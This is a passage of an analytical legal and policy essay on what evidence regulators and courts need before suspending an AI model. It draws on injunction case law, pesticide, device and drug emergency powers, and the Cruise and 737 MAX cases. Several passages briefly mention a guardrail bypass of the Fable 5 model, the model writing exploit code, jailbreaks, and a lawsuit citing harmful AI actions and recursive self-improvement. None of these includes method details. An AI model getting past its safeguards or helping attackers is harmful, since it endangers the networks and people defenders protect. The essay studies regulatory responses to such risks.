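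Judges readily accept that disclosing a trade secret causes irreparable harm, because no order can make a competitor forget it. A model's disclosure of instructions for a weapon is similar, provided the instructions were secret. A court could not protect instructions that the recipient could have found in a library.

Harm made up of many small losses is the hardest to classify. If a chatbot's bad advice costs each of two million users $15, money could repair the whole $30 million loss. But hardly anyone will sue over $15, and many users will never connect the loss with the chatbot. Courts sometimes treat harm as irreparable when it is too difficult to measure or trace, and that seems right here. The evidence can also be good, because with two million users it takes little time to establish how often the advice is wrong.

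### Three recent disputes

#### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

The fullest rulings concern the "supply chain risk" label, which restricted who could use Anthropic's Claude models but left them all in public use. The Pentagon applied the label under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on March 26, 2026. Her preliminary injunction blocked the government's measures in that case.

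On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It used four factors much like those in the sonar case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It weighed that harm against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The balance favoured the government, so the court did not consider who was likely to win. Amodei's public statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected had not helped Anthropic's claim of harm.

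Judge Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the balance in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found no evidence that the government's measures would avert "any specific articulable risk to national security". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and officials had apparently not considered less intrusive steps.

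The harm before Judge Lin was also larger. Her case covered a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government did not rebut evidence that the measures would cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. She also found that the measures discouraged people from speaking freely, which counts as irreparable harm in itself. The D.C. Circuit had seen no sign in April that Anthropic was speaking less.

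Judge Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Her earlier injunction had been in force for more than five months, and officials had not identified any harm from it. Considering that record was sensible, because an interim order partly tests each side's predictions. The test was imperfect, though, because the designation in the Washington case remained in force throughout.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude in its systems was a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

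#### Legion LegalTech and the June order

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the Fable suspension in June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company asked the court to cancel the order and claimed that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its complaint, which TechSpot quotes, added that a company cannot later regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension.

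"Existential" was a well-chosen word, because a threat to the existence of the business is one of the D.C. Circuit's exceptions for financial loss. But the claim was probably exaggerated. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint called Fable 5 "integral" to building and running Legion's platform, but the model had been available for less than four days, and Anthropic's older models remained on sale. The argument about losing competitive ground is better, though it is weaker when rivals have lost the same model.

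No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm whose lawyers represented Legion. A suspension of under three weeks can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

#### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists some of the practices the suit challenges, including recursive self-improvement,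 in which AI systems help build better AI systems. As of mid-November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

The plaintiffs rely on executives' warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity, and on documented cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems. The warnings describe the worst possible irreparable harm, but they don't show that it is likely before trial. The incidents are much better evidence that something will go wrong soon, but they involved far less harm. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs would have to connect the incidents to the predicted catastrophe, for example by showing that recent break-ins make one probable within the next year or two.

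If the plaintiffs ask for a preliminary injunction, California's test will help them a little. State judges weigh the likelihood of success against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. But a judge might well prefer a narrower order, because this one would stop five competitors at once, including work that creates no particular danger.

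### The June 2026 order under the four factors

If the Commerce Department had needed a judge's permission to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, it would probably have had to meet the ordinary four-factor test for a preliminary injunction. In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal labour agency must meet the same test as anyone else, unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Suppose instead that Anthropic had gone to court the day after Commerce issued its order.

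| Factor | Commerce asks for a suspension | Anthropic asks to have it lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to win | Doubtful, because using a hosted model may not be an export | Uncertain: a good argument about exports, but limited grounds for review |
| Likely irreparable harm | Very serious if it came, but the evidence did not show it was likely | Yes, because it could not recover its losses from the government |
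| Balance of hardship | Possible attacks, against lost revenue and disruption to customers | The same interests, but the court treats this factor and the next as one |
| Public interest | National security, against the loss of a tool for defenders | National security, against the loss of a tool for defenders |
| **Deciding factor** | **Irreparable harm** | **Public interest** |

Commerce would probably have lost on irreparable harm. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital could kill people, which is irreparable, but Commerce apparently had no evidence that Fable helped attackers more than models already on sale did. A judge could have adjourned for a day while someone compared Fable with those models. Evidence that the bypass let Fable find unknown flaws in difficult code would have changed the result.

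Anthropic's request would have been harder to decide. Anthropic could have argued, as Harvard Law Review does, that using a hosted model is not an export. But Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to show that the order violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded Commerce's powers, and courts rarely accept the second argument.

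Anthropic would have shown irreparable harm easily, so the public interest would have decided the case. The government's best precedent would have been the D.C. Circuit's April ruling, but that concerned the Pentagon's choice of its own supplier, whereas the June order took the models away from everyone, including people defending American networks. The result would probably have depended on what Commerce filed. In the sonar case, the Supreme Court deferred to officers who gave specific reasons. Lutnick's letter contained none, so a judge would have had little to defer to if Commerce had filed only that. A sworn statement from an NSA expert explaining how someone could remove Fable's guardrails might have kept the order in force for a few weeks.

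On June 12, then, either side could have lost if it had to ask a judge to act. The government used an export letter, which left Anthropic as the side that would have to go to court. This gave the government an advantage unrelated to the strength of the evidence, which is a good reason to require written evidence from officials who can suspend a model without going to court.

### Where regulators differ from judges

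A judge normally hears from both sides before granting a preliminary injunction, while a regulator may suspend a model after hearing only from the person who reported it, so a finding that harm is "likely" means less in a regulator's order. Two officials might both call an attack likely, but one who has read both the Amazon report and Anthropic's reply has much better grounds than one who has read only the report.

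Judges are also more detached than regulators. A regulator may have investigated the model, and will take the blame if it leaves the model running and a disaster follows. Hardly anyone will blame it for suspending a model to prevent an attack that would never have happened. This gives officials a reason to overestimate the danger, though a regulator that depends on the industry for expertise or political support may underestimate it.

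A plaintiff seeking an injunction must show both that the defendant is probably breaking the law and that harm will probably follow. But under a law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, the danger itself is the legal ground for suspension, so these two factors largely become one. A regulator with weak evidence of danger then cannot make up for it with a strong legal case.

Finally, a private applicant usually has to risk money on its prediction. American federal courts normally require security for the losses a wrongful injunction would cause, and English courts require a promise to pay compensation. The US government does not have to give security, and English courts do not usually demand the promise from a public authority enforcing the law. These exemptions make sense because officials might otherwise be afraid to act, but they also remove one of the main reasons an applicant has to be careful.

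## What product safety laws require before an immediate ban or recall

Regulators of pesticides, medical devices and consumer goods have had emergency powers for decades. Under most of the laws that grant these powers, a regulator needs less proof to act at once than to impose a permanent ban, but the danger must be more serious or more immediate.

### Immediate and permanent measures

The pattern is clearest in FIFRA, the US pesticide law enforced by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* allows EPA to cancel a pesticide's registration permanently. If the manufacturer asks for a hearing, EPA needs "substantial evidence" in the hearing record and must make detailed findings of fact. A contested cancellation can take several years, according to CropLife's *EPA Issues Emergency Order to Stop Use of Pesticide DCPA*. EPA can therefore suspend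 the pesticide in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard", normally after offering a quicker hearing. If there is no time for that hearing, EPA can issue an emergency order and hold the hearing afterwards.

Ordinary and emergency suspensions require likely harm over different periods, as EPA explained in an order against the weedkiller DCPA (Federal Register, 2024). For an ordinary suspension, courts require "a substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" during the year or two that a cancellation takes. An emergency order requires that the harm be likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing takes. EPA calls the emergency finding "even more preliminary" and compares it to a temporary restraining order, which a court issues while it considers a preliminary injunction.

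This rule is also useful for AI models. If a proper evaluation of a model takes three weeks, the case for an emergency order depends on the harm that could occur in those three weeks, which is usually much less than the harm that could occur over the model's lifetime. The main exception is irreversible harm, such as the theft of the model's weights.

EPA must also consider how serious and how probable the harm is, what the public gains from the pesticide, and how good its information is. It doesn't need a full economic study, because courts require only a "rough and ready balancing" of risks and benefits. They also tend to defer to the agency. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a Michigan court upheld an emergency order against the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, although the judge wrote that he would not have issued it himself. The order relied heavily on a disputed study of miscarriages in Oregon.

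Nobody can sell a pesticide without an EPA registration, and whoever wants to keep the registration always bears the burden of showing that the product meets the legal standard. Most AI developers need no such licence, so an AI regulator would normally lack EPA's advantage and bear the burden of proof itself.

The US Consumer Product Safety Act defines an "imminently hazardous consumer product" as one that presents "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to sue in a federal district court, where a judge can order a recall, because it cannot ban such a product on its own authority. It doesn't have to compare costs and benefits before it sues, but to ban a product permanently by regulation, it must find that no feasible safety standard would protect the public and that the ban's benefits bear a reasonable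 relationship to its costs.

The U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act if there is a "reasonable probability" that a medical device "would cause serious, adverse health consequences or death". The FDA must order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. Under its own procedures, the FDA first gives the company a chance to consult. It can order a recall only after offering the company a hearing. The recall can't take devices back from individual patients, or from hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous than leaving them in use. An AI regulator would need a similar exception for a hospital that depends on a model.

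The FDA's rules define "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. Whether a harm meets that standard depends on how many uses the official counts. Suppose a device kills one patient in every 100,000. It is very unlikely to kill any particular patient, but if 200,000 people use it, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one will die. A popular AI model answers far more than 200,000 requests, so an official could call almost any serious harm "more likely than not" by counting enough of them.

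In EU law, a product presents a serious risk when the probability and severity of the harm, taken together, "require rapid intervention". ERA's *Product presenting a serious risk*, from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition, which includes risks whose effects are not immediate. The definition is rather circular, because it uses the need for urgent action to identify the risks that justify urgent action. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for the EU's product alert system made it more precise. Under them, serious risks included a chance of more than 1 in 10,000 that a product would kill someone during its lifetime. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) now contains the criteria for consumer products.

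National authorities enforce this standard under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* and, for general consumer products, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*. The second regulation also lets the European Commission act across the EU against a serious risk.

| Law | Standard for immediate action | Decision-maker | Time limit | Standard for a lasting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | "Imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury | Federal district court, at the Commission's request | No fixed deadline for the court | For a ban: no feasible safety standard would be enough, and the benefits are reasonable for the cost |
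| US medical device law | "Reasonable probability" of serious harm or death | FDA | Hearing within 10 days of the order | For a recall: the same danger, after an opportunity for a hearing |
| US pesticide law (FIFRA) | "Imminent hazard", and an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing | EPA | The order expires after 90 days unless EPA begins cancellation | For a contested cancellation: "substantial evidence" in the hearing record |
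| EU product safety law | "Serious risk" that requires rapid intervention | National authority | At least 10 working days for the company to respond first, unless the matter is too urgent | No separate, higher standard |

### The EU rule on precaution

EU law also has a general rule on how much scientific evidence a precautionary measure needs. Its best-known statement is in *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), a 2002 judgment of the Court of First Instance, now the General Court. In December 1998, EU ministers had banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drugs and that the resistance would spread to people. Nobody had proved this link for the banned antibiotics, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on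 antibiotic additives* (2002).

Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, had a strong argument. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that first raised the concern, and said that the Danish data did not justify a ban. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes how Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied, without giving reasons, that the study added nothing new.

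The Court upheld the ban. It held that authorities don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not adopt "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time must provide adequate evidence of the risk. Authorities may reject their experts' advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Once the evidence meets that minimum, authorities decide how much risk society should accept, and judges intervene only for obvious errors by the authorities.

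For an AI model, a jailbreak that others have reproduced on difficult tasks would probably meet this minimum, but an argument unsupported by any test that a model might one day develop a dangerous ability would not. An official with only a plausible argument would first need to commission a test, even a hurried one.

The Court also let the ministers ban another of the four, bacitracin zinc, without a separate opinion from the committee, because research on similar antibiotics suggested it posed the same danger. By that reasoning, evidence about Mythos 5 could support action against Fable 5, since they were the same model with different safeguards, but it would be much weaker evidence against another company's model.

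The ban was provisional, which probably helped it survive. When Pfizer asked for the ban to be suspended, the Court of First Instance (1999) refused, partly because the authorities were due to re-examine it by the end of 2000. The judge also ruled that protecting public health must take precedence over economic considerations. That principle favours regulators less when suspending an AI model may itself endanger people, for instance by taking a security tool away from hospitals.

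### DCPA, August 2024

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, is a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. On August 6, 2024, EPA suspended every product containing it, the first emergency action of this type in almost 40 years (EPA, 2024).

The main evidence was a study of pregnant rats. At a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, the fetuses had lower levels of thyroid hormones, while the mothers were unaffected even at 10 milligrams. EPA estimated that some people who handled DCPA were absorbing as much as 2.42 milligrams. A lack of thyroid hormones before birth can permanently impair a child's brain development and motor skills.

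EPA also compared people's estimated exposure with 0.1 milligrams, the dose at which the rat fetuses showed no effect. It wanted exposure to be at least 100 times lower than that dose, allowing a factor of ten for differences between rats and humans and another ten for differences among people. For workers entering a field on the day of spraying, the worst estimate was more than 12 times higher than the no-effect dose. Even with the best available protective equipment, 37 of the 39 ways of handling the product that EPA examined remained a concern.

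EPA did not identify any child whom DCPA had harmed. It pointed out that the effects might not be obvious at birth and that people would be unlikely to trace them to a pesticide years later, so requiring confirmed cases would have been a poor test. EPA still had to infer that human fetuses would respond like rat fetuses and that its exposure estimates were realistic. Both inferences seem reasonable, and the highest exposure estimates were so far above EPA's safety level that even a large error would not have removed the concern.

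The manufacturer, AMVAC, had already stopped selling the product and had offered to limit how farmers used it. EPA replied that it could not enforce the sales pause, that farmers still had stocks, and that no workable combination of limits would remove the danger. It estimated that the suspension might cost growers of crops such as bok choy and kale up to 20 percent of their gross revenue, but that shoppers would hardly notice.

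EPA's weakest claim was that it had no time for a hearing. The agency had received the rat study in August 2022 and finished its exposure assessment in May 2023, then spent about a year discussing possible limits with AMVAC. A hearing of about four months would easily have fit into this delay, although the delay did not reduce the danger. AMVAC had also been slow to deliver the study, which EPA had ordered in 2013.

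No hearing examined this question. Harvard EELP's *EPA Finalized Voluntary Cancellation of Pesticide DCPA* (2024) reports that AMVAC told EPA it would give up its remaining DCPA registrations, and that the final cancellation took effect on October 23.

### Cruise's driverless cars, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

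The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

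On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, effective immediately, but still allowed tests with a safety driver. State rules let the DMV suspend a permit if it finds that the vehicles are not safe for the public or that the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. The DMV relied on both grounds.

The evidence about safety was mixed. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without a driver, and one crash can't show how often such crashes will happen. But the video showed how the software could fail, and the whole fleet ran it. When Cruise recalled the software in all 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary American traffic kills about one person every 80 million miles and injures many more. The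 accident rate alone might not have justified taking every driverless Cruise car off the road.

The missing information made the DMV's case much stronger. Cruise held the videos and the vehicle data, so the DMV had to rely on the company to learn about other failures. After the October 3 meeting, the DMV had good reason to doubt that Cruise would disclose them. Withholding information makes a company's reassurances less credible, though it does not prove that the product is dangerous. Those reassurances may be most of the evidence that the product is safe.

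Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone matters less. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. It concluded that Cruise had meant to show officials the video instead of describing the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept them from seeing the whole video. Even on this account, the DMV left the meeting without learning the most important fact about the crash.

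The closest parallel among AI developers is OpenAI's failure to submit a report that the AI Act required about one of its incidents. Anthropic's first public statement about Fable 5 also left out the important fact that the model had written code to exploit a flaw. But Amazon had warned officials, so they did not depend on Anthropic to learn of the problem.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. China grounded the model the next day, noting that both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The EU's aviation safety agency did the same on March 12 because it could not rule out that the crashes had a similar cause.

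On March 12 the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for grounding the MAX. The next day the FAA received refined satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths, and evidence from the wreckage about how the Ethiopian plane was configured after take-off. It grounded the MAX that afternoon, a few hours after Canada. The FAA still did not claim to know the cause, and its order described the similarities as a reason to investigate "the possibility of a shared cause".

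The regulators disagreed mainly about what to do while the cause was unknown. The FAA wanted data that positively linked the crashes, while the European agency acted because nobody could rule a link out. Applying the European approach to every accident would ground planes constantly, but statistical evidence supported it here. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights. If its true rate had been one fatal crash per five million flights, about normal for a modern airliner, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights would have been about 1 in 200. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because regulators would have noticed a similar coincidence in any new model, but it was still a good reason to suspect the plane.

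The FAA also had better information than the regulators who acted first. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had already warned pilots about a fault that could push the nose down, and Boeing was preparing a software fix. The Ethiopian crash was therefore evidence that the warning might not be enough, as well as possible evidence of a fault. The FAA seems to have given too little weight to what it already knew when it assessed the crash.

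Waiting three days had some value because the satellite data made the decision much easier to defend, but it also risked a third crash. Airlines were making about 8,600 MAX flights a week before the grounding. At a rate of two crashes per half-million flights, the chance of another crash in three days of normal flying was about 1.5 percent. The actual risk was lower because many countries had already grounded the plane. The FAA kept it out of service for 20 months, so grounding it three days earlier would have added little to airlines' losses.

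### What applies to a general-purpose model

Some of this applies directly to AI. Every customer of a hosted model may be using the same weights, so one well-documented failure can reveal a problem for all of them, as it did with Cruise's software. The DCPA case shows that an authority can act before finding a victim, provided it has measured both the danger and people's exposure to it. The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator should ask whether an earlier fix has failed. Likewise, a jailbreak that gets past a filter built to stop it may be more worrying than the original jailbreak.

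The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably have failed most of these legal standards on the evidence now public. Nobody had shown that serious harm was more likely than not, or that there was a substantial likelihood of it during the few weeks a proper evaluation would have taken. The order would have come closest to passing under the *Pfizer* rule, because the bypass was real and the NSA reportedly believed that someone could remove the guardrails. But a court applying that rule would have expected the scientific basis for the NSA's opinion, which no one has published.

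The comparison with ordinary products is also weaker because a general-purpose model often has no single defect. The MAX had a faulty flight-control system, which engineers could repair without making the plane worse at flying. Defenders also wanted Fable's disputed ability to find flaws in code. An official therefore has to assess a model use by use, much as EPA assessed DCPA's value crop by crop, and may find that the evidence justifies blocking only one use.

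Attackers also make past experience less useful. A rare jailbreak can become common within a day if someone publishes it, whereas a plane's fault doesn't become more common because someone has described it online. A low rate of misuse so far is therefore less reassuring than a low crash rate would be.

There is also usually no public count of how often a model is used. Aviation regulators can count flights, and the DMV could ask for miles driven. A provider can count requests to a hosted model, but one request may be a question about spelling while another sets an agent working for a day. For an open-weight model, nobody has a complete count. Without a count, ten reports of dangerous medical advice could mean that the model fails in one medical conversation in a thousand or one in ten million. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side-effect reports, since they often don't know how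 many people took the drug.

Even with a good count, officials would need something to compare it with. They can compare a new airliner with older airliners and a driverless car with human drivers, but there is no agreed normal rate at which a chatbot gives harmful advice or helps a criminal. The best substitute is probably to compare the model with older and rival models, as testers already do to check for added capability. This fails if those models share the fault, since a new model can match them and still be dangerous. In that case, an official could compare the model's medical advice with that of doctors or a telephone helpline. For help with cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is an attacker using ordinary software tools without an AI model.

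## How drug regulators act on early signs of harm

Drug regulators often have to judge a medicine's safety from a few dozen reports of patients who fell ill after taking it, without knowing how many people took it. American and European law lets them suspend a medicine on that kind of evidence, and statisticians have developed methods for assessing whether the reports point to a real risk.

### The American "imminent hazard" power

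The FDA normally withdraws a drug's approval only after offering the manufacturer a hearing, which can take many months. In 1962 Congress added a faster route. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend the approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

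The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, requires evidence "sufficient to show" a significant threat to health that officials should correct immediately and not allow to continue during a hearing. Officials may declare the hazard at any point in the chain of events that could end in harm, and "the occurrence of the final anticipated injury is not essential". If a drug raised liver enzymes in many patients, and such rises sometimes preceded liver failure, the Secretary could act on the blood tests before anyone's liver had failed. Officials must consider how many injuries they expect and how severe and lasting those would be, but the regulation doesn't specify how much evidence is "sufficient".

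Measures milder than suspension take longer. In a lawsuit that Louisiana brought over access to the abortion drug mifepristone, the judge asked whether the FDA could act at once if its review of the drug found a problem. The agency answered in its *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) that, apart from the Secretary's power to suspend, there are no "interim orders" it could issue. According to the brief, the FDA may need 75 days to order a new warning on a drug's label if the manufacturer resists. Changing the rules on how doctors prescribe a drug can take 120 days for the company's proposal and another 180 for the FDA's decision.

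The FDA's fastest formal power is also its most drastic, which is an awkward design. The agency works around this by issuing public warnings and asking companies to withdraw products voluntarily, as it did in April 2020 with every version of the heartburn drug ranitidine. This works only with companies that cooperate. An AI law that let officials suspend a whole model overnight but made them wait months to restrict one function would have the same fault.

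### Phenformin, 1977

A Secretary seems to have used the power only once, against phenformin, a pill that lowered blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes. The drug could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. On April 22, 1977, a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned for its immediate suspension. The FDA held a public hearing in May and sent its analysis to the Secretary, Joseph Califano, in June and July. He suspended the drug on July 25 but gave doctors and patients 90 days before general sales had to stop.

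The FDA's estimates of phenformin's harm were very uncertain, ranging from 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 users, and from 4 to 60 deaths a month. But even at the lowest estimate, the drug was about five times as deadly as other widely used drugs known to kill some patients who take them properly. An ordinary withdrawal would have taken another six to twelve months, during which the FDA expected 10 to 700 deaths. Norway and Canada had already stopped marketing the drug, and the FDA's own advisory committee had voted unanimously in October 1976 to remove it.

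Califano used five criteria:

1. How severe is the harm that the drug could cause before ordinary proceedings end?
2. How likely is that harm in the same period?
3. What would an immediate withdrawal do to current patients, given the other treatments available?
4. How likely is it that the ordinary proceedings will end in withdrawal?
5. Could anything else protect the public?

These would work well for an AI model with few changes. The third is missing from the emergency test in the proposed FRONTIER Act. The fourth is a useful restraint, because an official who doubts that a full investigation would support removing a product has little reason to remove it now.

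#### The court's review

Seven doctors and six of their patients sued to stop the suspension. In his *Memorandum and Order* in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), Judge Corcoran refused them a preliminary injunction. He asked only whether Califano had made a clear error of judgment or had failed to connect the facts rationally to his decision, and did not decide whether phenformin was too dangerous.

The doctors argued that "imminent hazard" meant a crisis, and a Senate report partly supported them by describing the power as one for exceptional emergencies. Corcoran preferred the reading that courts had given the same words in pesticide law, which required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm while the ordinary proceedings ran. The doctors also pointed out that much of the data was old. He answered that the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining the data that spring.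 This is fair, since old reports can take on a new meaning, but a regulator that often relied on this answer would have little reason to analyse its data promptly.

Another objection was that other drugs might be just as dangerous. Corcoran held that Califano could deal with one drug first. An AI developer would have a stronger case here, because attackers can switch to another model to do the same harm, while diabetics taken off phenformin were not seeking its side effect.

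Corcoran also rejected the claim that a suspension had to be immediate and total. He thought it "eminently reasonable" to withdraw the drug gradually and to keep supplying the few patients for whom its benefits outweighed the danger. The Commerce Department similarly let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in June 2026, but only after they had gone two weeks without access.

Corcoran refused the government's request for final judgment without a trial because the two sides still disputed important facts. He noted that the suspension might prove arbitrary if the doctors later showed that the FDA's calculations had no foundation. For the time being, he had to assume that the death estimates were valid, and they were the strongest justification for the order. The other evidence was conflicting medical opinions and a list of other countries' decisions.

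### The EU's urgent procedure

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a member state may suspend a medicine on its own territory when it needs to act urgently to protect public health. It must explain its reasons to the other member states, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency by the next working day. The letter that took Fable 5 out of use would not have met this requirement.

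A wider review starts when a government is considering suspending a medicine because of concerns raised by pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines already on sale. It also starts when a manufacturer tells the authorities that it has stopped selling a medicine for safety reasons, so a company cannot avoid a review by withdrawing its product. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers*, the agency publishes the concern that prompted the review and gives companies, doctors and the public up to 20 days to submit data. Its safety committee must make a recommendation within 60 days of receiving the case. A second body normally has 30 days to respond, and then national authorities or the European Commission act. The committee can adopt temporary measures while it is still assessing the science, according to the agency's guide to *Referral procedures*.

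The directive doesn't set a standard of proof for the first national suspension. The protection against an unjustified suspension is a review soon afterwards, in which experts from other countries examine the evidence and must take the medicine's benefits into account.

The agency must check whether the same concern applies to other medicines, including those of the same type, and widen the review if it does. A similar rule would be particularly useful for AI. Under such a rule, the officials who suspended Fable 5 would have had to repeat Amazon's tests on rival models, a comparison that Anthropic ended up making itself.

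### Finding a signal

Most early warnings come from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send when they suspect a medicine has harmed someone. In drug safety, a signal is a pattern in such reports that deserves investigation. The reports cost little to collect and can reveal problems that trials were too small to find. But people never report most side effects, and many of the illnesses they do report would have happened without the medicine.

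The most informative check compares the number of observed cases with the number expected by chance. To calculate the expected number, an analyst multiplies the number of people who took the drug by the background rate, which is how often the illness occurs without the drug over the same period. If two million people take a drug for a month and the illness normally affects one person in a million each month, the analyst should expect two cases by chance.

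#### When nobody knows how many people took the drug

Without a count of users, analysts can still compare reports with other reports. This is disproportionality analysis. Take an imaginary drug and a database of side-effect reports:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

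If liver failure makes up 2 percent of the reports on a drug and 0.5 percent of the reports on other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4. A common rule of thumb is to investigate if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

The ratio depends on what else people report about the drug, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. If the drug also causes a harmless rash and 3,000 people report it, the 20 liver failures make up only 0.5 percent of 4,000 reports. The ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although the drug is as dangerous to the liver as before. Publicity can raise the ratio by prompting people to report one particular illness.

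For this reason, a high ratio should usually lead to more investigation before anyone considers suspension. Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines*, searched the World Health Organization's database and found 756 reports of clots in the brain's veins among about 1.15 million reports on mRNA vaccines. That was only 0.07 percent of the reports, but enough to produce a statistically significant signal. Such a result cannot establish that the vaccines caused any of the clots.

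The same reasoning applies to complaints about chatbots. If 2 percent of complaints about one model concern dangerous medical advice, compared with 0.5 percent for other models, that is a reason to test its medical answers. But the difference may arise only because people ask that model medical questions more often.

#### Looking repeatedly without raising false alarms

Regulators receive new reports every week, and each time they test the growing data, they risk another false alarm. If a single test of a safe product has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19 percent after ten evenly spaced tests and about 25 percent after twenty, and it approaches certainty as testing continues.

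Sequential testing limits false alarms from repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With ten checks, a significance threshold of about 1.1 percent for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. Abraham Wald developed the basic method during the Second World War, partly for inspecting military supplies. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues later adapted it so that vaccine researchers could check their data continuously.

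Their version calculates a score from the observed cases, *c*, and the expected cases, *e*. When *c* is larger than *e*, the score is *c* × ln(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If researchers plan to keep watching until they would expect ten cases by chance, the score has to reach about 3.5 to count as a signal. With two expected cases, six observed cases score 2.6 and seven score 3.8, so the researchers need seven cases for a signal. If they had planned to check the data only once, six would have been enough.

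With this protection, regulators take somewhat longer to notice a real danger. One extra case may matter little for a rash but a great deal for a fatal illness.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause, April 2021

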